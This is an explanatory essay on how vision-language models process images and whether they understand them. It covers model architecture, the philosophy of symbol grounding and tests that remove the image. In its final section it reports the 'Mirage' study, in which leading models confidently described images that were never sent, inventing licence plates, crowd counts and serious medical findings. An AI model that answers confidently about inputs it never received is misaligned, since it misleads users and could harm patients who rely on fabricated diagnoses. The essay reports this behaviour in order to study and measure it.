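# Grounding and Understanding in Vision-Language Models: Does Interpreting an Image Require Closer Alignment of Visual and Linguistic Representations?

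## How a vision-language model takes in an image, and what is in dispute

A vision-language model is a program that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts, answer questions about medical scans and operate software from screenshots. Most join a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to a component that turns pictures into numbers. The models often describe images accurately, but researchers disagree about how far they can interpret images beyond describing them, and about what causes their failures.

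Suppose someone photographs an office desk with a monitor, a keyboard, a mug and a potted plant whose wilted brown leaves hang over the rim. Asked about the picture, a model correctly lists these objects and mentions the brown leaves. A colleague walking past would more likely remark that nobody has sat there for weeks. That remark depends on several details at once. A wilted plant beside a calendar still open at last month suggests an absence, while the same plant beside a steaming mug and a heap of papers suggests someone too busy to water it. A current model may well get this desk right. If a model misses the point, though, the error could arise at several different stages, and identifying them requires tracing how the model processes the photograph.

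### From pixels to an answer

LLaVA-1.5 is a convenient example because it has few parts and they are public. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, built it from the vision encoder of CLIP (an image-and-text system from OpenAI), a small adapter, and a language model named Vicuna. The model is old for this field, but *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) still describes these three components as the common template.

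The software first scales the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into 576 square patches, 24 rows of 24, each 14 pixels on a side. A plant that takes up an eighth of the picture's width and a sixth of its height covers 42 by 56 pixels, or about twelve patches, and the wilting has to be visible in them. Newer models can represent an image in more detail. Google's Gemma 4 family uses 16-pixel patches and allows between 70 and 1,120 visual tokens per image, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).

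The vision encoder then turns each patch into a vector, in this case a list of 1,024 numbers. A single number rarely has a readable meaning, but the way the vectors lie relative to one another matters. This is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two pointing in opposite directions. Cosine similarity is the sum of the products of the vectors' corresponding numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), it is 0.

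The encoder processes the image in layers. Each layer takes in a sequence of vectors and returns an updated version of each one that includes information from the others. For example, a simplified layer that gives a patch vector (1, 0) a weight of 0.75 and its neighbour (0, 4) a weight of 0.25 returns (0.75, 1) for that patch. Real layers calculate the weights from the vectors themselves, an operation called attention, and add further arithmetic. After many layers, the vector for a patch of leaf also carries information about the pot and the desk.

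The adapter converts these vectors from the encoder's format into the format of Vicuna's word vectors, which have 4,096 numbers each. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced the first LLaVA, whose adapter was a single linear map, in which every output number is a fixed weighted sum of the input numbers. For example, the linear map that turns (x, y) into (x + y, 2x, y) turns (3, 4) into (7, 6, 4), and doubling the input doubles the output. In the paper's notation, the adapter is H = W·Z, where Z holds the encoder's vectors, W the learned weights and H the converted vectors. LLaVA-1.5 uses two linear maps with a simple non-linear step between them, which raised its score on MME, a test of yes/no questions about images, from 1,323.8 to 1,355.2.

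The adapter that connects the image encoder to the language model needs little training. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes how engineers first freeze the encoder and the language model and adjust only the adapter, until the language model can reproduce the captions of the training images. They then tune the larger model on questions and instructions about images. Liu and colleagues used 558,000 examples for the first stage and 665,000 for the second, and the two stages together took about 26 hours on eight graphics processors. The language model had already learned its vocabulary from text before this training began. Much of the dispute is about whether an adapter trained so late and so briefly can convey more than the names of things.

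The adapter outputs 576 visual tokens, which are vectors in the same format as word vectors. These form one sequence with the vectors of the user's question, and the language model treats them as extra context. Its 32 layers process the whole sequence. From the result, the model calculates a probability for every possible next word, adds one word to the answer, and repeats. *Vision Inference Former* (2026) gives a formula in which the probability of each new word depends on the combined image-and-question sequence and all the words produced so far.

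A model is hard to judge by its descriptions because each word it generates also depends on the words before it. Once the answer has reached "an office desk with a monitor, a keyboard and a potted", the next word is likely to be "plant" whatever the photograph contains. Researchers call this expectation from text alone the language prior. A description can therefore be fluent, and even correct, while depending little on the visual tokens.

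Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, investigated what the intermediate layers contribute. They showed LLaVA-1.5 photographs of dogs and asked whether each image showed an animal. At each layer, they trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the dog's breed from the model's internal vectors. They then changed the question and measured how much the probes' accuracy fell. The wording made little difference in layers 1 to 4 but a large difference in the middle layers, where replacing "show" with "feature" cut accuracy by about 40% at layer 13. Changing the answer format from yes/no to 1/0 had little effect in layers 12 to 15 but reduced accuracy in later layers. Yu and Lee take this as a sign that the decision forms in layers 12 to 15. This order of stages is plausible, and it also appeared in two other models, with the boundaries shifted in one of them. But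 results from a yes/no question about dogs are weak evidence for where "reasoning" happens, and a probe shows only that information is available in a layer, not that the answer depends on it.

### What the encoder learns to keep

If the encoder gives a thriving plant and a wilted one the same vector, the adapter returns the same output for both, and no later component can distinguish them. This is why the encoder's training objective matters.

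*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on 400 million images with accompanying text. Linear projections map both encoders' outputs into a shared space. For each batch of 32,768 pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the true pairs and lowers it for the roughly one billion false combinations. The image encoder only has to keep information that helps match an image to its caption. If the caption under the desk photograph reads "my new office", training on that pair does not reward the encoder for recording the leaves.

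The same pressure may explain why these models are weak at relations between objects. In *Vision-language models (VLMs), explained (pt. 2)*, the cognitive scientist Trott reports a hypothesis that a batch will rarely contain two captions that differ only in a preposition, such as "dog under table" and "dog on table". An encoder could then score well by detecting the dog and the table while ignoring where they are relative to each other.

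The DINO encoders learn from images alone, broadly by learning to produce similar vectors for different crops of the same picture. *DINOv2* (2023) argues that captions only approximate what is in an image, so learning from them limits what an encoder retains. Its successor, *DINOv3* (2025), reaches leading results on a wide range of visual tasks with no further tuning of the encoder. *Eyes Wide Shut?* provides direct evidence that CLIP omits visual information. It collected pairs of images that CLIP treats as similar although they plainly differ, and used them to build questions on nine basic visual patterns. Leading systems of the time, including GPT-4V, often answered wrongly, and the patterns that were hard for CLIP tended to be hard for the full vision-language models.

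But captions sometimes do say what a picture means. "Forgot to water it again" under a photograph of brown leaves links the plant's appearance to someone's carelessness, which uncaptioned photographs of plants could not do, however many there were. Encoders trained on captions would therefore be expected to have an advantage once a language model is attached, and for some years they did. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested whether that advantage came from the captions or only from larger training datasets. They trained CLIP, which learns from captions, and images-only encoders on the same two billion web images, at sizes from one to seven billion parameters, then attached each to the same language model with the same adapter training. CLIP's scores on 16 question-answering benchmarks largely stopped improving after three billion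 parameters, while the images-only encoders kept improving and had the higher average from five billion.

So an image encoder can work well with a language model even if the encoder was never trained on text. Language still enters at a later stage, when the adapter and the language model learn from images paired with text. These benchmarks also don't test whether a model can infer what a neglected desk implies.

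### Assembled and native models

LLaVA-1.5 is an assembled model, meaning its encoder and language model were each trained before they were connected. A natively multimodal model is instead trained on images and text together from early on. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes late fusion, which LLaVA uses, from mid-fusion, where separate encoders feed a jointly trained core, and early fusion, where one network handles all inputs in one shared space. Much recent work takes the native approach. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) lists Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash among the models that take in visual data during base training, and in Kimi K3, even the vision encoder is trained from scratch. Gemma 4 keeps a separate encoder in every version except the unified 12B model.

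If late assembly keeps image and word apart, native models should do better, and some comparisons suggest they do. On *COHERENCE* (2026), a benchmark of documents that interleave images and text, the native Qwen3.5-35B outperformed the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B, which the paper classes as assembled. An and colleagues, however, class Qwen3-VL as a native, mid-fusion model. The comparison is weak evidence for native models because the classification is inconsistent and the two models differ in many other ways.

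Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs*, examined three assembled and three native models. In the assembled models, the visual vectors stay close to their original form through the early layers, while the text vectors change first. In the native models, the visual vectors change much earlier, and the visual and text vectors adapt to each other from the start. The two types of model therefore work differently, though Zhu and Wu concede that their training pipelines differ too much for a fully controlled comparison.

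Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, trained every component themselves, on common data and with equal total computation, and varied one design choice at a time. An encoder trained from scratch together with the language model did as well on visual questions as one pretrained separately, but no better when pretraining took a modest share of the computation. Removing the encoder lowered performance, especially on reading text and charts, even after they enlarged the rest of the network by the same 0.4 billion parameters. Models that spent the first 25% to 75% of training on text alone scored clearly lower on visual questions, although they trained on the same number of images in total. Early exposure to images therefore does seem to help, but training the encoder jointly, which sounds like a deeper form of integration, gave no advantage of its own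 on these tests.

### What "grounding" refers to

Arguments about whether such models are "grounded" often run together abilities that come apart in the desk photograph.

Engineers usually use "visual grounding" for localization, which means pointing to the image region that a phrase describes. Given the phrase "the plant", the model returns the coordinates of a box around the plant. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit hope that this ties a model's statements to evidence in the picture. They also cite work that found no causal link between training models to localize and a drop in how often they mention objects that are not in the picture.

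Philosophers usually mean referential grounding by "grounding", the connection between an internal state and the thing in the world it is about. The question comes from John Searle's Chinese room and Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish referential grounding from four other senses of the word and argue that training on images is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Their reason applies directly to adapters. Linking the word "plant" to a visual representation of a plant connects one internal state to another, which leaves open what makes either of them about plants.

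Interpreting an image means saying what it conveys beyond what it literally shows, here that the desk's owner has been away. A model could draw a perfect box around the plant without making this inference, and a language model with no camera could make it from a written description of the desk. Testing a model on both the description and the photograph can therefore help locate a failure. If the model makes the inference from the description but not from the photograph, the fault lies somewhere on the visual path. If it misses the inference in both, improving the link between image and word will not help.

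### The claim in dispute

The claim is that vision-language models list features without integrating them, and that deeper alignment between visual and linguistic representations would fix this. Alignment here means agreement between representations, not agreement with human values. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues defend a version of this claim in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026). They point to tasks that people find easy and models have failed, such as judging whether two circles overlap, completing visual analogies, or counting the legs of a three-legged chicken. They conjecture that many such failures come from difficulty translating between visual and linguistic representations.

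Either half could be true without the other. In the desk example, the encoder may have lost the brown leaves, or the language prior may have overridden them. The language model may also have received every detail and produced a list because its training examples were mostly lists, or because a list is a fair answer to "what does this picture show?". Better alignment is an obvious remedy in some of these cases but an odd one in others. People also use "deeper alignment" to mean at least three things, and much depends on which one is meant.

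One kind of alignment is similar geometry, or representational alignment: images that lie close together for the vision encoder should have captions that lie close together for the language model. Gideoni and colleagues give a pair of city photographs whose image vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.96 while their captions reach only 0.44, and a pair of bird photographs where the captions score 0.97 and the images −0.06. Their toy example shows why a linear adapter may be unable to correct such a mismatch. If one model places two concepts at 1 and 4, and another places them at (1, 1) and (4, 2), a linear map that sends 1 to (1, 1) must send 4 to (4, 4), so no linear map fits both. The second model's extra number holds information that the first model lacks. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that well-trained models converge on equivalent representations, is a prediction about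 this kind of alignment.

Functional alignment instead means that training can connect two representations so that the combination works on new cases. The cases must be new because, as Gideoni and colleagues point out, an adapter may just memorize its training data. In the desk example, one would train the adapter on photographs without wilted houseplants, using an encoder that separates wilted from healthy plants and a language model that handles the word "wilted" well, then test whether the assembled model applies the word to the desk photograph.

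The remaining sense concerns use, meaning whether the visual information changes the answer. One test is to replace only the wilted plant in the photograph with a healthy one and ask again. If the model still reports that the owner is away, the wilted leaves did not affect its answer, even if a probe can detect them in every layer.

Similar geometry, a good connection, use of the image and interpretation of it are different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for another. Two representations with similar geometry are usually easy to connect, though Gideoni and colleagues allow for exceptions. An easy connection is safe evidence of similar geometry only where the adapter is a plain linear map, which LLaVA-1.5's is not. A good connection can also deliver information that the language model does not use, and Zhu and Wu note recent findings that stronger alignment does not always improve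 performance. Nor is using the image enough for interpretation. A model that switches from "green leaves" to "brown leaves" when the plant changes has used the image, but it has only listed what the image shows.

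## Philosophical arguments about symbols, images and meaning

Showing that a model uses a photograph of a plant does not settle whether anything inside the model is about leaves. Philosophers debated versions of this question long before vision-language models existed. Their arguments often depend on what a camera would add to a machine that manipulates symbols. They disagree about the answer, and experiments can test parts of that disagreement.

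### Searle's room, with and without a camera

The best-known argument, in Searle's (1980) *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, began as a response to claims about a program that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Roger Schank's program at Yale could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, though the story doesn't say so, because the program contained general information about restaurants. This is a small piece of interpretation, much like inferring from a wilted plant that the desk's owner is away. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story. Searle called this claim "strong AI" and set out to refute it.

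Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He reads no Chinese. People pass him batches of Chinese writing along with rules in English, which tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to which others, going only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a story and questions, and they call what he hands back answers. He becomes so good at this that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, and he still does not understand a word. The argument has three steps:

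1. A computer program is a set of rules for manipulating symbols by their shape.
2. A person can follow any such rules, and give the right answers, without understanding what the symbols mean.
3. Therefore running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

Searle rejects the idea that the right program would be sufficient for thinking whatever hardware it ran on. He regards brains as machines that can think, and he allows that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain could think too.

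One common objection, the systems reply, is that the whole system of person, rulebook and scratch paper understands Chinese, even if the person doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorize the rulebook and do every calculation in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese, so the system wouldn't either. His answer assumes that a person must understand whatever a process inside them understands, which defenders of the systems reply deny. Searle accuses them of begging the question, but the same charge applies to him.

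Another objection to Searle's Chinese room argument bears directly on vision-language models. It holds that a computer inside a robot, with a television camera for seeing and limbs for acting, would understand what it was dealing with. Searle answers that he could be inside the robot in place of the computer. The camera would only give him more Chinese symbols to match by shape, and he would not know that they came from a camera or that some of the symbols he hands back move the robot's legs.

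This answer applies unchanged to LLaVA-1.5. The resized photograph has 112,896 pixels with three colour values each, or 338,688 numbers in total. Someone with unlimited patience could work through the model's arithmetic on those numbers by hand, arrive at the word "plant", and never learn that the numbers came from a photograph.

But what the person in the room knows may not matter. Searle points out that the robot reply already concedes something to him, because it adds causal relations with the outside world to symbol manipulation. A defender of the reply can accept this and hold that those relations give the symbols their meaning, whether or not any component knows of them. A neuron in a person's visual cortex does not know that its input came from a houseplant, yet the person sees the plant. Searle would say that the brain has the right causal powers and the robot lacks them. But he ties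 these powers to the brain's biological structure without specifying them further, so an experimenter would not know what to look for in a model. He calls it an empirical question whether other materials could have them.

### The dictionary and the zebra

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, recast the same worry as a problem that someone might solve. His example is trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese, so that every entry leads only to other entries. Codebreakers manage something similar with dead languages, but only because they already have a language and some experience of the world. Harnad thinks the task is impossible for a learner with no first language. He adds in a footnote that the whole of Chinese literature would help no more than the dictionary. A language model that has learned only from text is in a similar position.

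He argues that if symbols got their meaning only from other symbols, the chain of definitions would never reach anything outside itself, and any meaning would have to come from a reader. Human thoughts mean something without an outside reader, so at least some of the symbols in a mind must connect to something that is not a symbol.

Harnad proposes connecting symbols to the world through the senses, using two kinds of representation. To tell two horses apart, a person needs what he calls an iconic representation, a kind of copy of the pattern an object casts on the retina. Calling both of them "horse" requires a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that separate horses from mules, donkeys and anything else one might mistake for a horse. Elementary words name such categories, and other words can inherit their grounding. Someone who has learned to identify horses and stripes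 but has never seen a zebra could recognize one at first sight from the description "horse with stripes".

Harnad suggested neural networks as the mechanism for finding the sensory features that identify members of a category, and a vision encoder trained on captioned photographs looks very much like that mechanism. But a typical vision-language model differs from what he had in mind. He writes that an icon no more means its object "than the image in a camera does", so an image alone doesn't supply meaning. He also rejects the idea that a self-contained symbol system could be finished first and then connected to devices that let it see. LLaVA takes roughly that approach, adding a small adapter to a finished language model. Harnad argues that the only workable route starts from the senses and builds symbols on top of them. Natively multimodal models come closer to this, although they also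 learn from a great deal of text.

Harnad is unusual among these philosophers in offering a test. The system must be able to combine its symbols systematically and to discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. He says passing would not guarantee that the system had subjective meaning, but he thinks no better evidence is possible. His example of failure is a program that describes a scene fluently and answers questions about it, then reveals that it does not "know" that a telephone still exists after someone hangs up and leaves the room. People have gaps in their knowledge too, but not of that kind.

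### The octopus, and the case for text alone

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), updated the argument for language models. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns the statistical patterns of the messages, then cuts the cable and starts answering the messages itself. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. Because the octopus has only had access to the expressions, they conclude that it cannot have learned what the messages mean, however well its replies fit.

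The octopus thought experiment involves two claims. The first is that the octopus's replies mean nothing to the octopus. The second is that it would eventually give itself away, for instance when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it has never come across coconuts or ropes. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that current language models often answer this sort of question plausibly, which is evidence against the second claim. The first claim still stands because it doesn't depend on the octopus making mistakes.

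Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject Bender and Koller's idea of meaning. In *Meaning Without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), they argue that a concept gets much of its meaning from its role in relation to other concepts. A text-trained model can acquire many of those relations, so it can have important aspects of meaning without visual input. They add that determining what a model's states mean requires examining how the states relate to one another, not just the model's architecture or training data.

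Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this account only for a few words. The meaning of "and" may consist entirely in the inferences it permits, such as the step from "the plant is brown and dry" to "the plant is dry". But "plant" is supposed to pick out something in the world, and relations among words do not obviously do that.

In *Grounding the Vector Space of an Octopus* (2023), Anders Søgaard argues that what a word refers to is probably learnable from text, because patterns of co-occurrence reflect the world and stay fairly stable across languages and senses. A toy case shows how this could work. Suppose a language model places "red", "orange" and "yellow" at 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and a vision encoder trained without text places three groups of photographs at the same spacing. "Orange" must go with the middle group, but "red" could go with either end. If the language model also places "blood"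 at 0.5, and the vision encoder places a fourth group half a step beyond one of the ends, only one pairing of words with groups preserves all the distances. "Red" can then be matched to its photographs without any labels.

The toy case assumes that the two arrangements have the same geometry, but they may not, as the pair of city photographs showed. Even a perfect match would only pair word vectors with image vectors, which would not satisfy anyone who doubts that the image vectors are about anything.

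### Grounding as a matter of function

Coelho Mollo and Millière start from that remaining doubt and distinguish referential grounding from four other relations that people call "grounding". Sensorimotor grounding connects words to representations of perception and movement, so that "football" is linked to the look of a pitch and the feel of a kick. Relational grounding links words to other words, as "bachelor" is linked to "unmarried". Communicative grounding is what two speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing, such as asking someone to repeat a garbled sentence. Epistemic grounding links expressions to a store of facts, as in MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that looked up rules about blood infections.

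They argue by elimination that only referential grounding can solve Harnad's problem. They object to adapters because a link between two internal states leaves open what either state is about, and the same objection applies to links with other words or with a database. Conversation does not help either, because it relies on speakers whose words already mean something. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the only relevant kind but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

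Coelho Mollo and Millière are a little unfair to Harnad when they rule out his solution. They classify it as sensorimotor grounding, a link between one internal state and another. But Harnad says that the sensory representations connect to objects causally, through "a history of behavioral interactions with them". Coelho Mollo and Millière go on to require something similar themselves. The difference is that Harnad thinks the history has to pass through the senses.

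Their own account comes from teleosemantics, a family of theories on which a state's meaning depends on its function, in the sense in which a heart's function is to pump blood. Hearts have that function because pumping blood helped earlier animals with hearts to survive and reproduce. Applied to representations, the idea gives two conditions:

- **Information.** The state must carry information about something in the world, as smoke carries information about fire, and the system must use the state because it does so. The causal chain can be long.
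- **History.** Evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carries that information.

The history condition makes error possible. Smoke cannot be wrong about fire, but a neuron whose function is to detect edges is wrong when someone looks at Kanizsa's triangle, a drawing that makes people see edges where there are none. Even if a probe can read from a model's vectors that the leaves in the desk photograph are wilted, on this account the vectors represent wilted leaves only if the model uses them and training shaped them for that purpose.

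Coelho Mollo and Millière think text-only models can meet both conditions. Humans who live in the world wrote the text, so it carries information about the world. Indirect contact is often enough for people too, since most have never been near enriched uranium but can still talk about it. For the history condition, they rely mainly on later training, in which developers tune a model towards answers that human judges prefer. Where judges prefer true answers, this training favours internal states that help the model get facts right.

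Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, more tentatively, that predicting text may sometimes be enough for grounding, citing Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues trained this small model only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. Nanda and colleagues later found directions in its internal vectors that encoded whether each square was empty or held the current player's or the opponent's piece. When they edited the vectors to turn an opponent's piece into the player's own, the model's predictions changed to suit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a game has fixed rules and a small set of objects, and they expect similar results from ordinary text only in limited domains.

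One objection to the argument from tuning comes from the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod, who finds it odd that a fairly marginal stage of training should determine whether a system's states have meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is does not determine whether its states have meaning, since many simple organisms have meaningful internal states. A harder objection is that judges reward what they believe. Wherever the judges are right, a state that tracks what they find convincing would do as well in training as a state that tracks the truth, so the training history alone does not settle which of the two the state represents. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard worries like this, about exactly which content a state has, as misguided once theories of content are treated as scientific explanations. That may be reasonable for edge detectors, but it is harder to accept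 for a chatbot, where the difference between what is true and what is convincing matters a great deal.

If text-only models can satisfy the conditions, images are not necessary for referential grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that images are not sufficient, and CLIP is their main example. CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions, and they think it a poor candidate for referential grounding because they see no standard of success in that training beyond the matching itself. They say that models like LLaVA inherit whatever grounding the language model already had, and that the adapter adds only a sensorimotor link.

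Both verdicts are open to question on their own terms. If Othello-GPT came to track the board because that helped it predict moves, CLIP could come to track dogs because that helps it find the right caption among 32,768. They need to explain why the argument works for Othello-GPT but not for CLIP. They also describe LLaVA as keeping the language model's weights frozen, but this is true only of the first stage of training. The second stage changed those weights, and if the correct answers in its data depended on what the pictures showed, this looks like the kind of learning history that the theory requires. It remains unclear how much of that history such a brief stage can supply.

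In an essay for the Brains Blog after the paper's publication in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière keep the general conclusion but point to better candidates. Vision-language-action models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, learn from images, language and records of a robot's movements together, so training favours visual states that help the robot act successfully. In a comment under the essay, Wojciech Kryszak asks how this differs from an ordinary industrial controller, whose internal settings engineers also choose because they produce successful behaviour. The theory can partly answer this, because its conditions concern only representation. A simple device might have a few representations, and Coelho Mollo and Millière repeatedly deny that having them amounts to understanding.

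### Learning by acting

Farkaš, Vavrečka and Wermter (2025), in *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?*, argue that training on a fixed collection of images and text gives a model at best a shallow understanding. Children learn concrete concepts before abstract ones, and they learn by doing things and seeing what happens. Concrete words such as "dog" are therefore connected directly to the world through perception, action and emotion, while words such as "democracy" depend more on language. A multimodal model learns both kinds at once from data that others have gathered. It picks up correlations between pictures and words, but causal knowledge requires intervening and considering what would have happened otherwise.

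On this view, giving a system a camera helps only if the system can also move. A child who stops watering a plant, sees it droop, and then revives it learns something that they might not learn from any number of photographs of drooping plants. Farkaš and colleagues also hold that multimodal models have no nonverbal model of the world, and so rely on words even for tasks that people would solve with mental images, such as imagining an object rotating.

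The premise that passive training cannot yield causal knowledge is doubtful, because text and captions contain the results of other people's interventions. A caption such as "Forgot to water it again" records something like an experiment, and many people know that unwatered plants die without having seen it happen to their own. Othello-GPT also learned from a fixed set of game records and never tested moves of its own, yet it acquired an internal representation of the board, and altering that representation changed its predictions in sensible ways. An Othello board is far simpler than a kitchen, so this does not refute Farkaš and colleagues, but it shows that passive learning can produce more than a list of correlations. Farkaš and colleagues acknowledge that progress is fast and that better models may narrow the gap.

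### Why behaviour is not enough

Farkaš and colleagues treat understanding as a matter of degree that behaviour can reveal. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) explains why behaviour can mislead. Block imagines a machine that must hold a typed conversation for an hour. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite, and in principle programmers could list all the sensible ones. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints its next line. The machine would converse as well as an intelligent person by looking up its replies. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

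Block's conclusion is narrower than Searle's. Searle denies that any program is enough for understanding, while Block leaves open that the right program would be enough and argues only that an observer cannot identify it from the answers.

Nobody could build Block's machine, but his argument requires only that it be logically possible. A photograph given to LLaVA-1.5 has 338,688 values, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of possible photographs has more than 815,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. With real models, the concern is a partial version of the machine, in which stored associations cover the familiar cases that make up the test. A model that answers "two" when asked how many legs a chicken in a picture has may be relying on such an association and not on the image.

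A lookup table quickly becomes too large to store when details combine, however. With 1,000 kinds of object and 20 relations such as "under" or "holding", there are about 20 million scenes of two objects in one relation. Three objects linked by two relations give about 400 billion, a thousand times the number of images CLIP was trained on. Testing unfamiliar combinations is therefore a good way to detect a lookup table from a model's behavior. Such tests do not show which process a successful model uses instead, so finding that out requires examining its internal states.

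### What each view predicts

Evidence bearing on these arguments comes from removing the image, presenting combinations absent from the training data, and examining or altering internal states. Not every author discusses all three, so some of the entries below are inferred from the author's premises.

| View | If someone removes the image | On novel combinations | Inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
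| Searle | No prediction, since fewer symbols go in | No prediction | No computational finding would show understanding |
| Harnad | Answers about the scene should collapse if words rest on vision | A grounded model should recognize its "zebras" at first sight | Complex concepts should reuse the sensory features of their parts |
| Bender and Koller | A model left with words alone should fail on unfamiliar, concrete problems | The same failure | Patterns of expressions, without intentions to communicate |
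| Piantadosi and Hill; Søgaard | The model loses facts about this picture but keeps the meanings of its words | Success wherever text supplies the relations, so a written description should do about as well | Relations among word states should resemble human ones and, for Søgaard, match those among image states |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Words keep their reference; if answers stay the same, the model was not using its visual states | No direct prediction, since simple states can represent too | Altering a state that represents something should change the answer accordingly |
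| Farkaš and colleagues | Much of the performance should survive, because language carries it | Failures where the answer depends on causes or on picturing a change | No model of the scene that works independently of words |
| Block's lookup table | Answers stay the same if the table lists questions alone | Failure outside the list | Whole answers retrieved, with no reusable parts |

If a model's score did not change when the image was removed, that would be evidence against crediting the model with vision, but it would not distinguish Harnad's view from that of Farkaš and colleagues. Combinations of tests separate the two views better. If a model passes Harnad's zebra test but cannot work out what would happen if someone turned the plant's pot around, the problem is a lack of action or imagery more than the link between words and pictures. Internal states also need careful interpretation.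 Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's representations may not match human concepts, so a probe trained to find "wilted" could miss a state that plays the same role but categorizes the world differently.

No benchmark score, high or low, could refute Searle's conclusion. He grants that we would find it irresistible to credit a robot with understanding if it behaved like a person over a wide range of situations, but only until we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. Benchmarks could hardly refute Bender and Koller's claim about meaning either, because it follows from their definition, but experiments could test their predictions about what a text-only system would get wrong. Piantadosi and Hill's account also rests on a definition of meaning that experiments can't refute, but an experiment could show that a model's concepts relate to one another quite differently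 from a person's.

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model whose random starting weights happen to equal those of a fully trained model. The two models would answer every question identically and have the same internal states, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only the trained one refers to anything, because only it has the right history. On this view, even a complete examination of a model's behaviour and internal states could not establish referential grounding without a record of how the model was trained. Such an examination could still provide evidence against grounding in particular cases, since a state that the model never uses fails their information condition whatever its history.

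The positions of Harnad and of Farkaš and colleagues are easier to test. Harnad would have to accept a system that could combine its symbols and identify and describe everything they refer to. Farkaš and colleagues say that behaviour can test understanding, but they also define deep understanding as human-like, so a model that solved every problem in an unhuman way might still not qualify. Søgaard's proposal is the easiest to test. If word vectors and image vectors were arranged too differently for anyone to pair them without labelled examples, his proposed way of getting from text to reference would fail.

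## Tests that remove or blur the image

Early datasets for visual question answering, the task of answering a written question about a picture, contained many questions that a system could get right from the wording alone, which inflated reported accuracies. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) recounts how researchers tried to fix the tests. In 2017, Goyal and colleagues rebalanced a widely used dataset with pairs of similar images that give the same question different answers. In 2018, Agrawal and colleagues built test sets in which the usual answers differ from those in the training data, so that a system does badly if it relies on answers it has learned to associate with a question's wording. In 2024, Chen and colleagues found the same flaw in popular later benchmarks, where models could answer a substantial fraction of the questions without the image.

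As a control, researchers ask a question with the picture, then ask it again without the picture. Suppose a model answers "a plant" when asked what is in the pot on the desk, and gives the same answer with no photograph attached. Its first answer is then not evidence that it saw the plant, or that it ignored the photograph, since a person could say "a plant" after looking carefully or just by guessing. Researchers can use the control to identify correct answers that should not count as evidence of seeing. Whether the model can see is a separate question, and commentators on recent results have sometimes confused the two.

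### Descriptions of pictures that nobody sent

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran this control on the leading models of late 2025. They first wrote Phantom-0, 200 open-ended questions about images that do not exist, ten in each of 20 categories. One question is what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". They sent the models each question without an image or further instructions. GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of replies that did neither.

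All the frontier models Asadi and colleagues tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, gave confident answers of this kind more than 60% of the time on average. When asked for a licence plate number, Gemini 3 Pro answered BYR 3342, from Texas, and it counted exactly ninety-eight people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image, such as an ECG or a photograph of a mole. The findings it invented were heavily skewed towards illness, including heart attacks and melanoma.

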